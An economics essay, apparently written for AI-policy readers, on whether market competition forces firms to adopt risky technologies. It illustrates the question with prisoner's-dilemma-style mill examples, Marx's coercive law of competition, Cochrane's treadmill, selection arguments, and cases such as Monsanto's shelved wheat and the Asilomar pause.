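# Whether competition forces firms to adopt risky technologies, and how market structure changes the pressure

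## What the claim says, and three ways rivalry can play out

A firm can often raise its profits with a technology that puts other people at risk. Karl Marx gave one of the best-known versions of an old argument that competition forces the firm to adopt it. If the firm refuses, it loses business to rivals that adopt the technology, and eventually it must follow them or close. Its owners' view of the risk therefore makes no difference to what the industry does.

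The argument has become common in discussions of artificial intelligence. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarded version, in which firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind firms that put speed first, and a company that delays a new model for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. If competition does force firms to adopt risky technologies, appealing to managers' consciences will achieve little, and only a change in the market or the law can help. If it does not, managers who adopt a dangerous technology have chosen to, and others can fairly blame them.

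Factory smoke is a simple example from outside AI. *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) uses it as the standard case of a business that harms its neighbours. Suppose two mills in one town sell the same cloth, and either could install a furnace that burns cheap, dirty coal. The mill that did so would make its cloth at a lower cost, and the people downwind would breathe the smoke. Smoke does steady harm, whereas many technologies carry only a chance of disaster, but the same reasoning applies if we multiply the size of the damage by its probability.

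### Three links

The claim contains three statements, and each of them can be false on its own.

One possibility is that the firm can't survive without adopting the technology. A mill that keeps its clean furnace has higher costs than its rival, which could reduce its profit for decades or bankrupt it within a year. Strictly speaking, competition forces the mill to switch only if keeping the furnace would lead to bankruptcy or something close to it, such as shareholders replacing the manager.

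For the claim to hold, the harm must also fall mostly on people other than the firm. Economists call such an effect an externality, meaning a part of the cost or benefit of an action that falls on others and that the person acting does not count. Helbling (2017), in *Externalities*, gives the example of a polluter who considers direct costs and profits but leaves out other people's health care bills or the tourists who stay away. Penn State's *Externalities and the Social Cost of Carbon* defines the social cost of an action as its total cost to all members of society, including the decision-maker. Suppose the clean furnace costs the mill £13,000 a year to run, the dirty one costs £10,000, and the smoke does £5,000 of damage to the neighbours. The dirty furnace then saves the mill £3,000 but costs the town as a whole £2,000 more. A mill that had to pay for the damage would keep the clean one.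 But Coase pointed out that stopping the smoke also harms the mill, so the existence of an externality does not settle whether the smoke ought to stop. If the damage came to only £1,000, the town as a whole would do better with the dirty furnace.

Finally, the firms must be unable to solve the problem by agreement. The two mills might promise each other to keep their clean furnaces, or the neighbours might pay them to do so. Helbling says that such a bargain over an externality requires well-defined property rights, low bargaining costs, and no uncertainty or hidden information. Coase's list of bargaining costs includes finding the people to deal with, negotiating, drawing up a contract and checking that everyone keeps to it. When smoke drifts over thousands of households, these costs can easily exceed the gains from a bargain. An agreement between two mill owners involves far fewer people,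 but each owner still has to find out whether the other is keeping to it.

### Rivalry for customers and races for a prize

How hard rivalry presses on a firm depends on market structure, meaning how many firms there are and how large they are, how easily a newcomer can enter, how close the rivals are to one another, and how the reward is divided among them. *Death of an old star…evolution of a new one* (2019), a paper from the economics consultancy Oxera, distinguishes competition within a market from competition for the market, using much the same terms as Geroski's *Competition in Markets and Competition for Markets* (2003). Counting firms is not enough to judge the pressure, because a market with one dominant firm can still be very competitive if outsiders are ready to replace it.

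If one of two competing cloth mills charges slightly more than the other, it loses some of its trade and keeps the rest. In a patent race, the firm that finishes just behind may get nothing. Economists call a rivalry like the patent race a contest, in which each firm's chance of the reward, or its share of it, depends on how far it leads the others. The textbook chapter *An Introduction to Contests* uses the same mathematics for an indivisible prize that one contestant wins and a divisible prize that contestants share. In both cases, contestants pay for their efforts even if they lose.

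In a common form of the theory, which Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, traces to the economist Gordon Tullock, a firm that invests *G*₁ against a rival's *G*₂ wins with probability

*p*₁ = *G*₁ʳ / (*G*₁ʳ + *G*₂ʳ)

The exponent *r* measures how decisive the contest is, meaning how much a small lead raises a firm's chance of winning. At *r* = 0, investment makes no difference and each firm has an even chance. If one firm invests 3 and the other 2, the leader wins 60% of the time at *r* = 1 and about 84% of the time at *r* = 4. When *r* is high, a firm can lose most of what it hoped to win through a short delay, so a race for a single prize can put much more pressure on two firms than ordinary market competition between them. Models of AI races build on contests of this kind.

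### Compulsion, matching and restraint

Each of the two mills either holds back or adopts the dirty furnace. To show how rivalry affects that choice, the numbers below give one mill's profits on an invented scale. The other mill faces the same payoffs. The numbers leave out the harm to the neighbours.

| This mill | Its rival | Compulsion | Matching | Restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 6 | 6 | 6 |
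| Adopts | Holds back | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Holds back | Adopts | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Adopts | Adopts | 4 | 3 | 3 |

In compulsion, a mill whose rival holds back gets 9 by adopting and 6 by holding back. If the rival adopts, the mill gets 4 by adopting and 2 by holding back. Adopting is therefore a dominant strategy, a choice that leaves a player better off whatever the other player does. Both mills adopt and get 4 each, though they would have got 6 each if both had held back. This is an equilibrium, because neither mill can do better by changing only its own choice.

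This game is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the argument for the bad outcome requires only that each player know his own payoffs. A mill owner need not distrust his rival or have any opinion of him. Convincing each owner that the other is honest would not change the outcome, since an owner profits most by undercutting a rival who holds back.

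Even here, the table doesn't show whether the firm *must* adopt. A dominant strategy is the one that pays best whatever the rival does, but whether the firm has to follow it depends on how much it can afford to lose. If the owner can live on a profit of 2, he can refuse the technology on principle and stay in business. But if the mill owes its creditors more than 2 a year, refusing would leave him unable to pay them.

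In matching, the lone adopter makes only 5, perhaps because some buyers refuse cloth from a smoky mill. A mill now does best to hold back if its rival holds back (6 against 5) and to adopt if its rival adopts (3 against 1). Neither choice is dominant, and there are two equilibria, one in which both mills hold back and one in which both adopt. Each owner's best choice therefore depends on what he expects his rival to do. If he puts the chance that his rival will hold back at *p*, he can expect 1 + 5*p* from holding back and 3 + 2*p* from adopting, so holding back is better only when *p* is above two thirds. Two owners who would both rather keep the air clean can still fill the town with smoke because neither is confident enough that the other will hold back. Heal and Kunreuther, economists who study choices that reinforce one another, show that a group can in principle be tipped from an inefficient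 equilibrium to an efficient one that everyone prefers.

In restraint, each mill does better by holding back whatever its rival does. It gets 6 rather than 4 if the rival holds back, and 5 rather than 3 if the rival adopts, perhaps because the soot spoils the cloth. Holding back is therefore the dominant strategy, and both mills end at the outcome they like best. Competition in this market works against the adopter, so no promise or law is needed to keep the furnaces clean.

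Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, found the same three patterns in analyzing how two equal blocs might interact, along with a fourth in which each side prefers to do the opposite of the other. He also divided the better outcomes that people fail to reach into those that sustain themselves once everybody expects them and those that need coercion or an enforceable contract. Mutual restraint sustains itself in matching but needs enforcement in compulsion.

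An outsider who sees smoke coming from both mills cannot tell which of these two situations they are in. Schelling's hockey players, for example, kept playing without helmets after one of them suffered a brain injury from a stick. Many believed a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, which suggests compulsion. Another player thought it foolish to go without one but did so because the others did, which fits matching at least as well.

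All three games assume that the mills do better when both hold back than when both adopt. If adopting together gave them 8 each, because cheap cloth brought in new buyers, only the neighbours would want a rule against it.

### What moves an industry from one game to another

The game depends on how much a mill gains by adopting in each of two cases. If its rival holds back, the gain is 3 in compulsion, −1 in matching and −2 in restraint. If its rival adopts too, the gain is 2 in compulsion and matching and −2 in restraint. Anything that shifts these gains far enough changes the game.

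The loss from falling behind affects both at once, since the customers one mill loses are largely the customers the other gains. Under compulsion, a lone adopter makes 9 and its cautious rival makes 2. If buyers are loyal, each makes 5 instead, while both still make 4 if both adopt. Each mill then does better by holding back, whatever the other does, so compulsion has become restraint. A highly decisive contest has the opposite effect, because it widens the gap between the leader and the firm just behind.

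The adopter's own share of the harm also matters, as does how the harm reaches it. Suppose a court makes every mill with a dirty furnace pay damages of 3.5. In compulsion, a lone adopter's payoff then falls from 9 to 5.5 and each joint adopter's from 4 to 0.5, so a mill does better to hold back whatever its rival does. (With damages between 2 and 3, the result is Schelling's fourth pattern, in which one mill adopts and the other does best to stay clean.) Now suppose there is no court, but smoke from even one mill leads buyers to shun all cloth from the town, which costs each mill 4 whether or not it adopted. A lone adopter gets 5, its clean rival gets −2, and two adopters get 0 each, which is the matching pattern. When a disaster hurts every firm regardless of which ones adopted, a firm has good reason not to adopt first but no reason to stay clean once another firm has adopted.

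The outcome also depends on what rivals can see. In the table's version of compulsion, each mill chooses once, without seeing the other's choice. Suppose instead that an owner who has held back can see his rival's smoke and install the same furnace a quarter of the way through the year. The mill that moved alone earns at the rate of 9 for that quarter and 4 for the rest, an average of 5.25, which is less than the 6 it gave up. The mill that copied averages 3.5, less than the 4 it would have had by adopting at the outset. This is also a case of matching. An adopter still profits from moving alone if it can keep its lead for more than two fifths of the year. Choices differ a good deal in how visible they are. As Schelling noted, a resignation in protest is bound to be visible, a person can show a loaded gun or hide it, and someone who has kept a public pond clean may have no means of proving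 it. Work inside a company's own laboratory is much harder to see than chimney smoke, and a rival may learn of it only when the product goes on sale.

With more than two firms, it also matters how many must hold back together before they do better than if everyone had adopted. Schelling showed that this number can change in quite different ways as a group grows. When whalers ration their catch, those who hold back gain nothing, however many they are, if enough others, including newcomers, hunt without limit. When whalers share the cost of a lighthouse, a group of a certain size breaks even however many others use the light without paying.

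## The view that competition leaves firms no choice

In the compulsion game, a mill that held back while its rival adopted earned 2 when it could have earned 4, and its owner might have been able to live on 2. People who think competition leaves firms no choice expect him to go bankrupt. Cleaver, in *The Concept of Relative Surplus Value*, finds this view in Charlotte Brontë's novel *Shirley* (1849), set when English textile workers were breaking the machines that had replaced them. One of the workers asks a Yorkshire mill owner, Mr Moore, to bring in his new machines more slowly. Moore replies that he is only one clothier among many. He says that if he stopped while the others rushed on, he would be "trodden down" and bankrupt in a month, and that his bankruptcy would not feed anyone's children.

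Many capitalists and political economists of the period saw competition the same way. But Moore doesn't explain why he would go bankrupt. His old machines work as well as they did last year, so if they made a profit then, it isn't obvious why they wouldn't now.

### An article worth a shilling

Marx answered the question in the first volume of *Das Kapital* (1867) with an example in old English money, which had twelve pence to the shilling. A twelve-hour working day in some trade produces twelve articles. Each article uses up sixpence of materials and equipment, and the hour of labour in it adds another sixpence, so it is worth a shilling. One capitalist then finds a way to make twenty-four articles in the same day. Each still uses up sixpence of materials and equipment, but the half-hour of labour in it adds only threepence, so by the same reckoning it costs ninepence.

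In Marx's theory, an article's value depends on the labour time it normally takes across the whole trade, so for the moment it is still worth a shilling. The innovator could charge that and gain an extra threepence on each one. But he has twice as many articles to sell and must lower his price to find buyers for them all. He charges tenpence, which undercuts everyone else and is still a penny more than each article is worth by his own method.

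The table gives the accounts for one working day. The first two rows are Marx's figures, and the other two follow from them if wages stay the same.

| | Articles | Price of each | Receipts | Materials and equipment | Wages | Left for the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old method, before the change | 12 | 12d | 12s | 6s | 5s | 1s |
| New method, one firm only | 24 | 10d | 20s | 12s | 5s | 3s |
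| New method, once all have it | 24 | 9d | 18s | 12s | 5s | 1s |
| Old method, once the rest have the new | 12 | 9d | 9s | 6s | 5s | −2s |

The innovator's daily profit triples, from one shilling to three. As other firms copy the method, the normal value of the article falls to ninepence, the price falls to match, and each owner who has adopted the method makes a shilling a day again. An owner who has kept the old method now loses two shillings a day, and he was already losing one when he had to match the innovator's price of tenpence. The last firm therefore adopts the method to stop a loss, whereas the first adopted it to make an extra profit. Marx describes the followers, not the innovator, as subject to a "coercive law of competition".

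Most economists today reject the labour theory of value, but the example works without it in any market where the price falls towards the cost of the new method. It does require thin margins. The owner using the old method made a penny on each article, and the price fell by threepence. If he had been making fourpence on each, he would have been poorer after the change but still in business.

### Working hours and the Staffordshire potteries

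The new method in this example puts nobody in danger, but earlier in the book Marx discusses the very long factory hours that endangered workers, including children. He first argues that if overwork shortens workers' lives, employers must keep replacing them, so it would seem to be in employers' own interest to allow a shorter day.

He replies that the employer loses little if there is always someone else to hire. He quotes an account of American slavery in which owners lost their motive to keep slaves alive once traders could supply cheap replacements. In England, he says, the replacements came from Ireland and the farming counties. Pottery was one of the trades in which workers died youngest, yet it had no shortage of potters. In 1785 Josiah Wedgwood estimated that 15,000 to 20,000 people worked in the whole trade, and by 1861 the pottery towns alone had 101,302 inhabitants.

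Most of the men on overtime whom a factory inspector questioned in the late 1840s said they would much rather work ten hours for less money. They told him they couldn't refuse the longer day because so many people were out of work that others would take their places at once. Their answers count against the objection an economist might raise, that the workers had agreed to these hours and could have asked for higher pay in return. Young children could hardly have done so either.

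Marx concludes that none of this depends on "the good or ill will of the individual capitalist", since free competition imposes the same laws on all of them. In support, he cites a petition from early 1863 in which 26 firms with large potteries in Staffordshire, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, asked for "some legislative enactment". The firms deplored the evils of the trade but wrote that no "scheme of agreement between the manufacturers" could prevent them. Marx adds that competition stopped each firm from limiting children's hours by itself, which the potters do not say in the passage he quotes. They wanted a common rule, meaning a limit that binds every competitor at once, and some AI developers have since wanted the same.

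Employers who ask Parliament to restrict them, as the potters did in their petition, are more believable than employers who plead ruin to escape a restriction. In 1833 the silk manufacturers claimed that they would have to stop their works if they could no longer employ children of any age for ten hours a day. They got an exemption, and according to Marx a later investigation showed the claim to be a deliberate lie. The potters had no such obvious motive to lie. Still, a large firm can gain from a law that costs its smaller rivals more, and the 26 firms were large.

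Employers did sometimes agree among themselves. When the price of cotton rose, mill owners in Blackburn agreed to shorten working time for a fixed period, which ended around November 1871. Marx doesn't accuse anyone of breaking the agreement, but it limited only working time, and owners could still compete in other ways. The richer owners, who both spun and wove, used the fall in output to expand at the expense of the small ones. The small employers then urged their own workers to campaign for a nine-hour day and promised money for it.

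One fact in Marx's notes fits his argument less well. A factory inspector reported in 1855 that Prussian factory hands worked at least ten hours a week more than their English competitors, whose hours the Factory Acts had shortened. If firms with longer hours always won, the Prussian mills should have been driving the English ones out of business. Yet by Marx's account, 1860 was the most prosperous year the English cotton trade had known. English mills presumably had other advantages that made up for the shorter day, and a firm with such advantages can exercise some restraint and still compete with rivals that show none.

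### The farmer's treadmill

The agricultural economist Willard Cochrane described a similar process among American farmers in *Farm Prices: Myth and Reality* (1958), and called it a treadmill. In an invented example, each of many thousands of farmers grows 1,000 bushels of grain at a total cost of $800 and sells them at $1 a bushel, for a profit of $200. A new seed then raises the yield to 1,100 bushels at the same total cost.

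The first farmer to plant it makes $300, because his extra hundred bushels are too few to affect the price. His neighbours notice and plant it too, and the total harvest grows. People eat roughly the same amount however cheap food becomes, so the price has to fall a lot before they buy the extra grain. Suppose it falls by 2% for every 1% added to the harvest. When half the farmers have the new seed, the price is 90 cents, and farmers make $190 with the seed or $100 without it. When nearly everyone has it, the price is 80 cents, the typical farmer makes $80, and the few who still plant the old seed make nothing. They sell their land, often to a neighbour who adopted early and can afford it. Then the process starts again with another seed or a better tractor.

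At every stage, a farmer did better with the new seed than without it. Yet farmers as a group ended up worse off than when they began, whereas the owners in the shilling example ended up where they started. The difference comes from the demand for food. Buyers now get 10% more grain for 12% less money, so much of what the farmers lost has gone to their customers. Cochrane wanted the government to impose a common rule on farming by limiting total output, but in 1963 American wheat growers voted down a programme of mandatory limits.

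### Selection without intention

Mr Moore, the potters and the farmers on the treadmill can all see the pressure on them and respond to it. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, showed that the argument doesn't require firms to do either. When the future is uncertain, any decision can have several outcomes, so a firm can't know in advance which decision will earn the most. Alchian therefore looked at which firms survive rather than what they are trying to do. He concluded that the firms that make a profit survive and those that make losses disappear, however good the reasons for their decisions.

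He imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. Someone who knows which road that is can predict where the traffic will be once the other cars have run out of fuel, even though none of the drivers knew. If the petrol then moves to a different road, the cars stranded there start up again, and the pattern of traffic changes although no driver has changed course. In the same way, an economist could predict that an industry will end up with a cheaper furnace even if no mill owner replaces the one he has, because the mills that happen to have the cheaper furnace grow and the others close.

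A firm that goes without a new technology faces the same disadvantage whatever its reason. Cleaver observes that mill owners whose workers kept new machines out were at a disadvantage to owners who had them. An owner who refused the machines on principle would have been in the same position, and could have kept refusing only until his losses closed the mill.

To survive in Alchian's account, a firm needs only some profit, not the largest possible profit, and it only has to outdo its actual competitors. He remarks that the prize in a race goes to the fastest runner even if all the runners loaf. If no mill installs the dirty furnace, no mill fails for lack of one. Selection can favor adopters only once some firm has adopted, which is more likely when there are many firms. If each firm independently has a 5% chance of being willing to adopt, the chance that at least one is willing is about 10%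 in an industry of two firms and 92% in an industry of fifty.

Luck also affects which firms survive. Alchian argues that the more uncertain the world is, the more likely profits are to go to the venturesome and lucky rather than to the careful. He borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss a coin once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses his lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing by chance alone, so a firm's long survival is poor evidence that its managers chose well.

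Suppose a technology raises a firm's profits every year but also carries a 1% chance each year of a disaster that would ruin the firm. After ten years, about 90% of the firms that adopted it are still in business, and they have had ten years of higher profits with which to undercut the firms that did not. Those cautious firms may have closed long before enough disasters have happened to show that they were right.

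Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, used selection to defend the standard assumption that firms maximise their returns. Managers may act from habit or by chance, but if their behaviour happens to match what a well-informed profit-maximiser would do, the business prospers and expands. If it doesn't, the business loses resources and needs outside money to keep going. Friedman's claim is stronger than Alchian's because he argues that the market pushes firms towards the most profitable behaviour, even though a modest profit would be enough to survive. Sidney Winter objected, among other things, that selection will be weak where competition is weak. Friedman's argument also allows for an exception, since a rich owner or a government can keep a firm that abstains from a risky technology alive for as long as they are willing to pay.

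Friedman thought that asking businessmen to explain what they do was about as useful as asking eighty-year-olds why they had lived so long. By that standard, the Staffordshire petition is weak evidence. It would be better to compare potteries that cut children's hours with potteries that didn't, and see which closed.

### Rivalry between states

Selection can also operate between countries. Allan Dafoe's *On Technological Determinism* (2015) argues this in defending technological determinism, roughly the idea that technology follows its own path and shapes society along the way. Scholars mostly use the term to dismiss one another's claims. Many of them are constructivists, who think that a technology is shaped by the interests and choices of the people involved. Dafoe suggests a mechanism that could make the determinists right, which he calls military-economic adaptationism. A society that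 rejects a more productive tool or a better weapon risks losing to one that adopts it, so economic and military competition limit the paths that societies can follow.

Dafoe thinks determinists and constructivists can each be right, depending most prominently on the scale at which one looks. Over a century and across many countries, competition may well determine which technologies spread, while people in a single workshop or ministry have a good deal of freedom over what they do this year. That freedom could be important for a dangerous technology, because a ten-year delay, though minor over a century, might give engineers enough time to learn how to make the technology safe.

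The mechanism should also be weaker where there is less rivalry. Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns faced little foreign military pressure for more than two centuries and let its firearms fall behind Europe's. After American warships arrived in 1853, it rearmed quickly. PoliSciData, a website that summarises political science research, describes statistical work which found that countries adopt new technologies faster when power is spread more widely among them. Changes in the concentration of power came before changes in the speed of adoption, as one would expect if rivalry were the cause, though some third factor could have driven both. The finding covers new technologies in general, most of which are not especially dangerous.

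### From cheaper to more dangerous

The same is true of much of the argument that competition leaves firms no choice. The ninepenny article and the high-yielding seed both benefited the people who bought the goods. Showing that firms must adopt a cheaper method does not by itself show that they must adopt a harmful one, because that also requires the harm to fall on somebody else.

Among these writers, only Marx really argues that the harm falls on others, when he explains why employers could wear out their workers with so little loss to themselves. He also argues that abstaining firms fail, and he uses the potters and the events in Blackburn to support the claim that firms can't solve the problem by agreement. Cochrane argues that farmers who don't adopt fail, and he assumes that so many farmers couldn't agree to hold back. Alchian and Friedman argue only that unprofitable firms disappear.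 Their reasoning applies to harmful and harmless methods alike, and it treats each firm as acting separately. Dafoe's mechanism assumes that rivals keep competing, without an agreement or a higher authority to stop them. For weapons, at least, no one needs to argue that the harm falls on others, because weapons are made to harm others.

A small change to the shilling example shows how much depends on who bears the harm. Suppose the new method uses a boiler that sometimes explodes, and that the damage averages *h* pence an article. The maker bears a share *s* of the damage and other people bear the rest. His cost is then 9 + *sh* pence, against 12 pence by the old method, so competition forces the boiler on the trade whenever *sh* is less than 3. Its social cost is higher than that of the old method whenever *h* is more than 3. Firms therefore have to adopt a method that does more harm than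 good when

3 < *h* < 3/*s*

If makers bear all the damage, *s* is 1 and no value of *h* fits. Competition then favours safety, because a firm whose boiler did more than threepence of damage per article would have higher costs than its rivals and lose business to them. If makers bear a quarter of the damage, they have to adopt any boiler that does between threepence and a shilling of damage per article. If they bear none of it, they have to adopt the boiler however much damage it does.

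This reasoning uses average costs. A boiler that explodes once in fifty years may look cheap for most of that time, so the market can favour it even when its owner would have to pay for all the damage. Owners often couldn't pay the full amount. The owner of a mill worth £10,000 can lose no more than that, so if his boiler does £1,000,000 of damage to the surrounding town, he bears at most 1% of the loss.

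## The view that firms keep room to choose

On the classical view, an owner can refuse a profitable technology only until his losses put him out of business. How soon that happens, and whether it happens at all, depends on how much pressure the market puts on firms that earn less than they could. Several economists think this pressure is considerably weaker than Friedman supposed. Some historians add that earlier choices helped determine which technology became the cheapest, so competition alone can't explain why firms adopted it.

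### Firms are not organisms

In *Biological Analogies in the Theory of the Firm* (1952), the economist Edith Penrose attacked comparisons between firms and living things, including Alchian's. As Levallois explains in *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?*, Penrose argued that an analogy explains something only if the two things work in similar ways, and that firms differ from organisms because the people who run them have purposes. She also disliked the politics of the comparison, which gave the growth of firms "an aura of 'naturalness' and even inevitability". In a footnote she quoted John D. Rockefeller, who had compared a large business to a prize rose that a gardener grows by sacrificing the buds around it.

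Penrose also objected on logical grounds. As Gojon (2023) summarises her argument, an economist who can work out which firms will survive must know what makes a profit, and a businessman could then know it too. By the same reasoning, the drivers in Alchian's example could have found out which road had the petrol.

This weakens the idea that selection works blindly, but it hardly helps an owner who wants to keep his clean furnace. If businessmen can tell what pays, they will adopt it sooner than selection would have forced them to, and Penrose herself traced the growth of firms to the search for profits. Her argument does, however, restore the owner's responsibility for his choice.

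### Habit and slow selection

Friedman thought managers' habits didn't matter because the market would weed out the bad ones. Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, examined that claim with simple models of an evolving industry. Winter (2016) recalls in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* that whether it held depended on several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned. Meanwhile, researchers at what is now Carnegie Mellon University had found that large firms set many prices and output levels by standard procedures and local negotiation, without calculating the best choice each time.

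Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter built such routines into *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). They still expected the most profitable firms to drive out others, but they saw that market conditions can change which routines are most profitable. A furnace that makes money while coal is cheap may lose money when coal is expensive, and selection then starts to favor firms without that furnace before it has driven them out.

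Selection can also be very slow. Suppose two mills start with the same capital and reinvest the same share of their receipts, but each pound invested returns £1.10 a year at the dirty mill and £1.09 at the clean one. The clean mill would still be more than half the size of its rival after 75 years. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, the introduction to a special issue of a management journal, describes models by Carroll and Harrison in which weaker strategies often persist if they gain a large enough foothold early on. It also describes Barnett's finding that large organisations can be weak competitors and still survive because their size protects them.

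The surviving firms are not necessarily the scrupulous ones. A firm that can ignore the market for a while may use the time to keep a clean furnace, or to put off replacing a dirty one that should have gone years ago.

### Why the most profitable firms may not last

*Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) presents a model in which a firm that maximises profit is certain to fail eventually, while some firms that don't maximise it may survive forever.

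The result depends on defining profit as the money that owners and investors expect to take out of the firm, with later payments counting for less. In the model, earnings vary at random, every available plan carries some risk, and adding capital brings diminishing returns. The firm fails when its capital reaches zero.

Money left in the business protects it against bad years, but each extra pound of protection is worth less than the one before. An owner who wants the largest total payout therefore lets capital build up to a certain level and withdraws everything above it. Since the reserve never grows beyond that level, a long enough run of losses will one day wipe it out. A more patient owner, who takes out less than the firm earns on average, lets the reserve keep growing. If his firm starts with capital *y*, earns *m* a year on average with variance *s*, and pays out a steady *w* that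 is less than *m*, its chance of never failing is

1 − exp(−2(*m* − *w*)*y*/*s*)

A mill with £100,000 of capital might earn £10,000 a year on average, with a standard deviation of £20,000. If the owner takes out £8,000 a year, the mill has a 63% chance of lasting forever. If he keeps a clean furnace that costs £1,000 a year and still takes out £8,000, the chance falls to 39%. If he takes out £7,000 instead, it returns to 63%, so he can pay for the furnace out of his own income without making the mill less safe.

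A firm can pursue aims other than profit only if its investors let it. In Dutta and Radner's model, firms compete for capital, and a firm that can only just match the going rate of return must maximise profit or go without funds. A firm that could earn more has a surplus, which its owner may spend on something other than profit. Such firms exist in the model if firms differ enough in productivity, or if no start-up costs are sunk. Where start-up costs are sunk, the result fails if rivals can copy the best firm instantly and without limit.

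The theorem should be applied cautiously for two reasons. First, profit maximisers can take a long time to fail. With interest at 5%, the profit-maximising owner of the same mill would keep about £84,000 in the business, and by the model's formulas the firm would last about 120 years on average. Second, the model's firms compete for investors but not for customers. In Marx's shilling example, the price fell until the old method lost money every day, and an owner whose average earnings are negative can't save his firm by taking less out of it. Dutta and Radner's preliminary work suggested that rivalry for customers guarantees neither the survival of profit maximisers nor their failure.

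In the model, a profit-maximising owner near bankruptcy behaves as if he cared only about survival. As his reserve grows he accepts more risk, and when it is full he picks the plan with the highest average earnings, however variable they are. The model covers only risks to his own firm, not risks to others.

Blume and Easley's *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (2002) reached a result closer to Friedman's. Its firms can grow only by reinvesting what they earn, and bad luck plays no part. Under reasonable conditions, owners who maximise profit drive out equally patient owners who don't. Patience also matters, because survival depends on the return on investment multiplied by the weight the owner gives to next year's money. If the dirty mill returns 1.10 and its owner's weight is 0.94, the product is about 1.03. If a clean mill returns 1.09 and its owner's weight is 0.97, the product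 is about 1.06, and the dirty mill dwindles if those figures persist. When Blume and Easley added investors who disagreed about which firms would do well, some unprofitable firms survived because mistaken investors kept funding them.

Weak selection can favour harmful technologies too. Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, points out that a firm with market power may gain by spite. If a mill gives up 2 units of profit in a way that costs its rival 5, it is poorer but better placed to outlast the rival. An unprofitable dirty furnace might still spread this way if it hurts rivals more than its owner.

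### Who chose the efficient machine?

The furnace example assumed that the dirty technology was cheaper. David Noble's *Forces of Production* (1984) examines how one technology becomes cheaper than another, using the history of automated machine tools, which cut metal parts. In record-playback, which General Electric developed in the late 1940s, a skilled machinist made the first part while the machine recorded its movements on tape, and the machine then replayed the tape to make copies. In numerical control, a programmer worked out the cutter's path from a drawing and put the instructions on tape, which moved much of the skill from the workshop to an office.

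Numerical control won out over record-playback. Noble argues that managers liked numerical control because it promised them control over the work, and that the US Air Force, which had little concern for cost, paid to develop it and then bought the machines for its contractors. Record-playback never had such a large backer, so nobody knows how cheap it might have become.

The difficulty with this account is that record-playback could copy only what a machinist could do by hand. The Air Force wanted aircraft parts with complicated curves, which were extremely hard to cut accurately by hand, so it had a good technical reason to prefer numerical control. Numerical control also spread to countries with quite different relations between managers and workers. How firms used it varied more. Gert Hartmann and colleagues (1983) compared British and West German factories and found that the German ones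 tended to leave more of the programming to the machinists. Competition may have determined which machines firms bought while leaving them to decide who would run them.

Michael Piore and Charles Sabel argue in *The Second Industrial Divide* (1984) that mass production did not become dominant through efficiency alone. Nineteenth-century districts such as Lyon, with its silk, and Sheffield, with its cutlery, had combined skilled workers with adaptable machines, and small firms in central and northern Italy were doing well by similar methods in the 1970s. Karel Williams and colleagues replied in *The End of Mass Production?* (1987) that real factories mix mass production and flexible methods so freely that it is often impossible to say which system a factory uses. If so, it is hard to show that an industry ever faced a choice between the two. And by Piore and Sabel's own account, the small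 firms relied on local institutions that discouraged them from competing by cutting wages, so their room to choose depended partly on something like a common rule.

Even if Noble is right, most of the choices were made early, many of them by the Air Force. A small machine shop buying equipment thirty years later faced prices set by other people's decisions.

### A claim that can explain too much

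The philosopher Jon Elster raised a different kind of objection in *Marxism, Functionalism, and Game Theory* (1982). He argued that Marxists often explained an institution by showing that it benefited capitalists. The benefit explains the institution only if something connects them, such as people who foresee the benefit or a process that removes whoever lacks it. Competition could be such a process, but showing this requires evidence that firms without the technology shrank or closed for that reason.

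To test the claim that competition forces firms to adopt profitable technologies, one has to estimate the profit without looking at what firms decided. Otherwise the claim fits any history. If a firm adopts a technology, one can say competition forced it to, and if no firm does, one can say the technology wasn't profitable. The strongest evidence against the claim would be a firm that refused a lawful technology for many years without losing its place in the market, even though buyers accepted the technology and rivals used it at a profit.

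Such records are hard to find. In *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, lists many technologies that people have held back despite their apparent value. In several cases, the law held them back. American regulators, for instance, barred human trials of vaccines against strep A for decades. That is good evidence that a government can stop a technology, but we can't infer from it whether a firm could have refused the technology alone.

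Genetically modified food is also on her list, and there one firm did hold back. Monsanto had developed a wheat that tolerated its weedkiller, much like the soybeans that American farmers had already widely adopted, but it shelved the wheat in May 2004. No American law forbade the crop, although regulators had not finished reviewing it. North American farmers export a great deal of wheat, and buyers in Japan and Europe had said they didn't want the modified kind. Many farmers feared losing those customers even if only their neighbours planted it. Low profit explains the decision well, and the profit was low because of the buyers' tastes. When Argentina approved a different modified wheat in 2020, it made sales conditional on Brazil, its main customer, agreeing to import it. In the terms of the two mills, Monsanto's decision was restraint, but it is not evidence that a firm can resist a profitable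 technology.

The pause in recombinant DNA research is a better case for the critics. In 1974 Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked colleagues worldwide to put off certain experiments that joined genes from different organisms, because nobody knew how dangerous the results might be. No law required the pause, but the scientists involved appear to have complied until a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on precautions in February 1975. Distaste for the work played no part in the decision, and the work was plainly valuable. But the pause lasted only months, all the competing scientists stopped together, and there was no product to sell yet.

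By 1978 a product, human insulin, was in sight, and the rivalry looked quite different. A Harvard team using human genetic material had to work in a high-security laboratory in England to satisfy the American rules on federally funded research. Genentech, a young private company, and its partners built the gene chemically, which required much lighter precautions, and they produced human insulin first. The rules still held, but a team that had to take more care now lost time to its rivals.

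### How long the slack lasts

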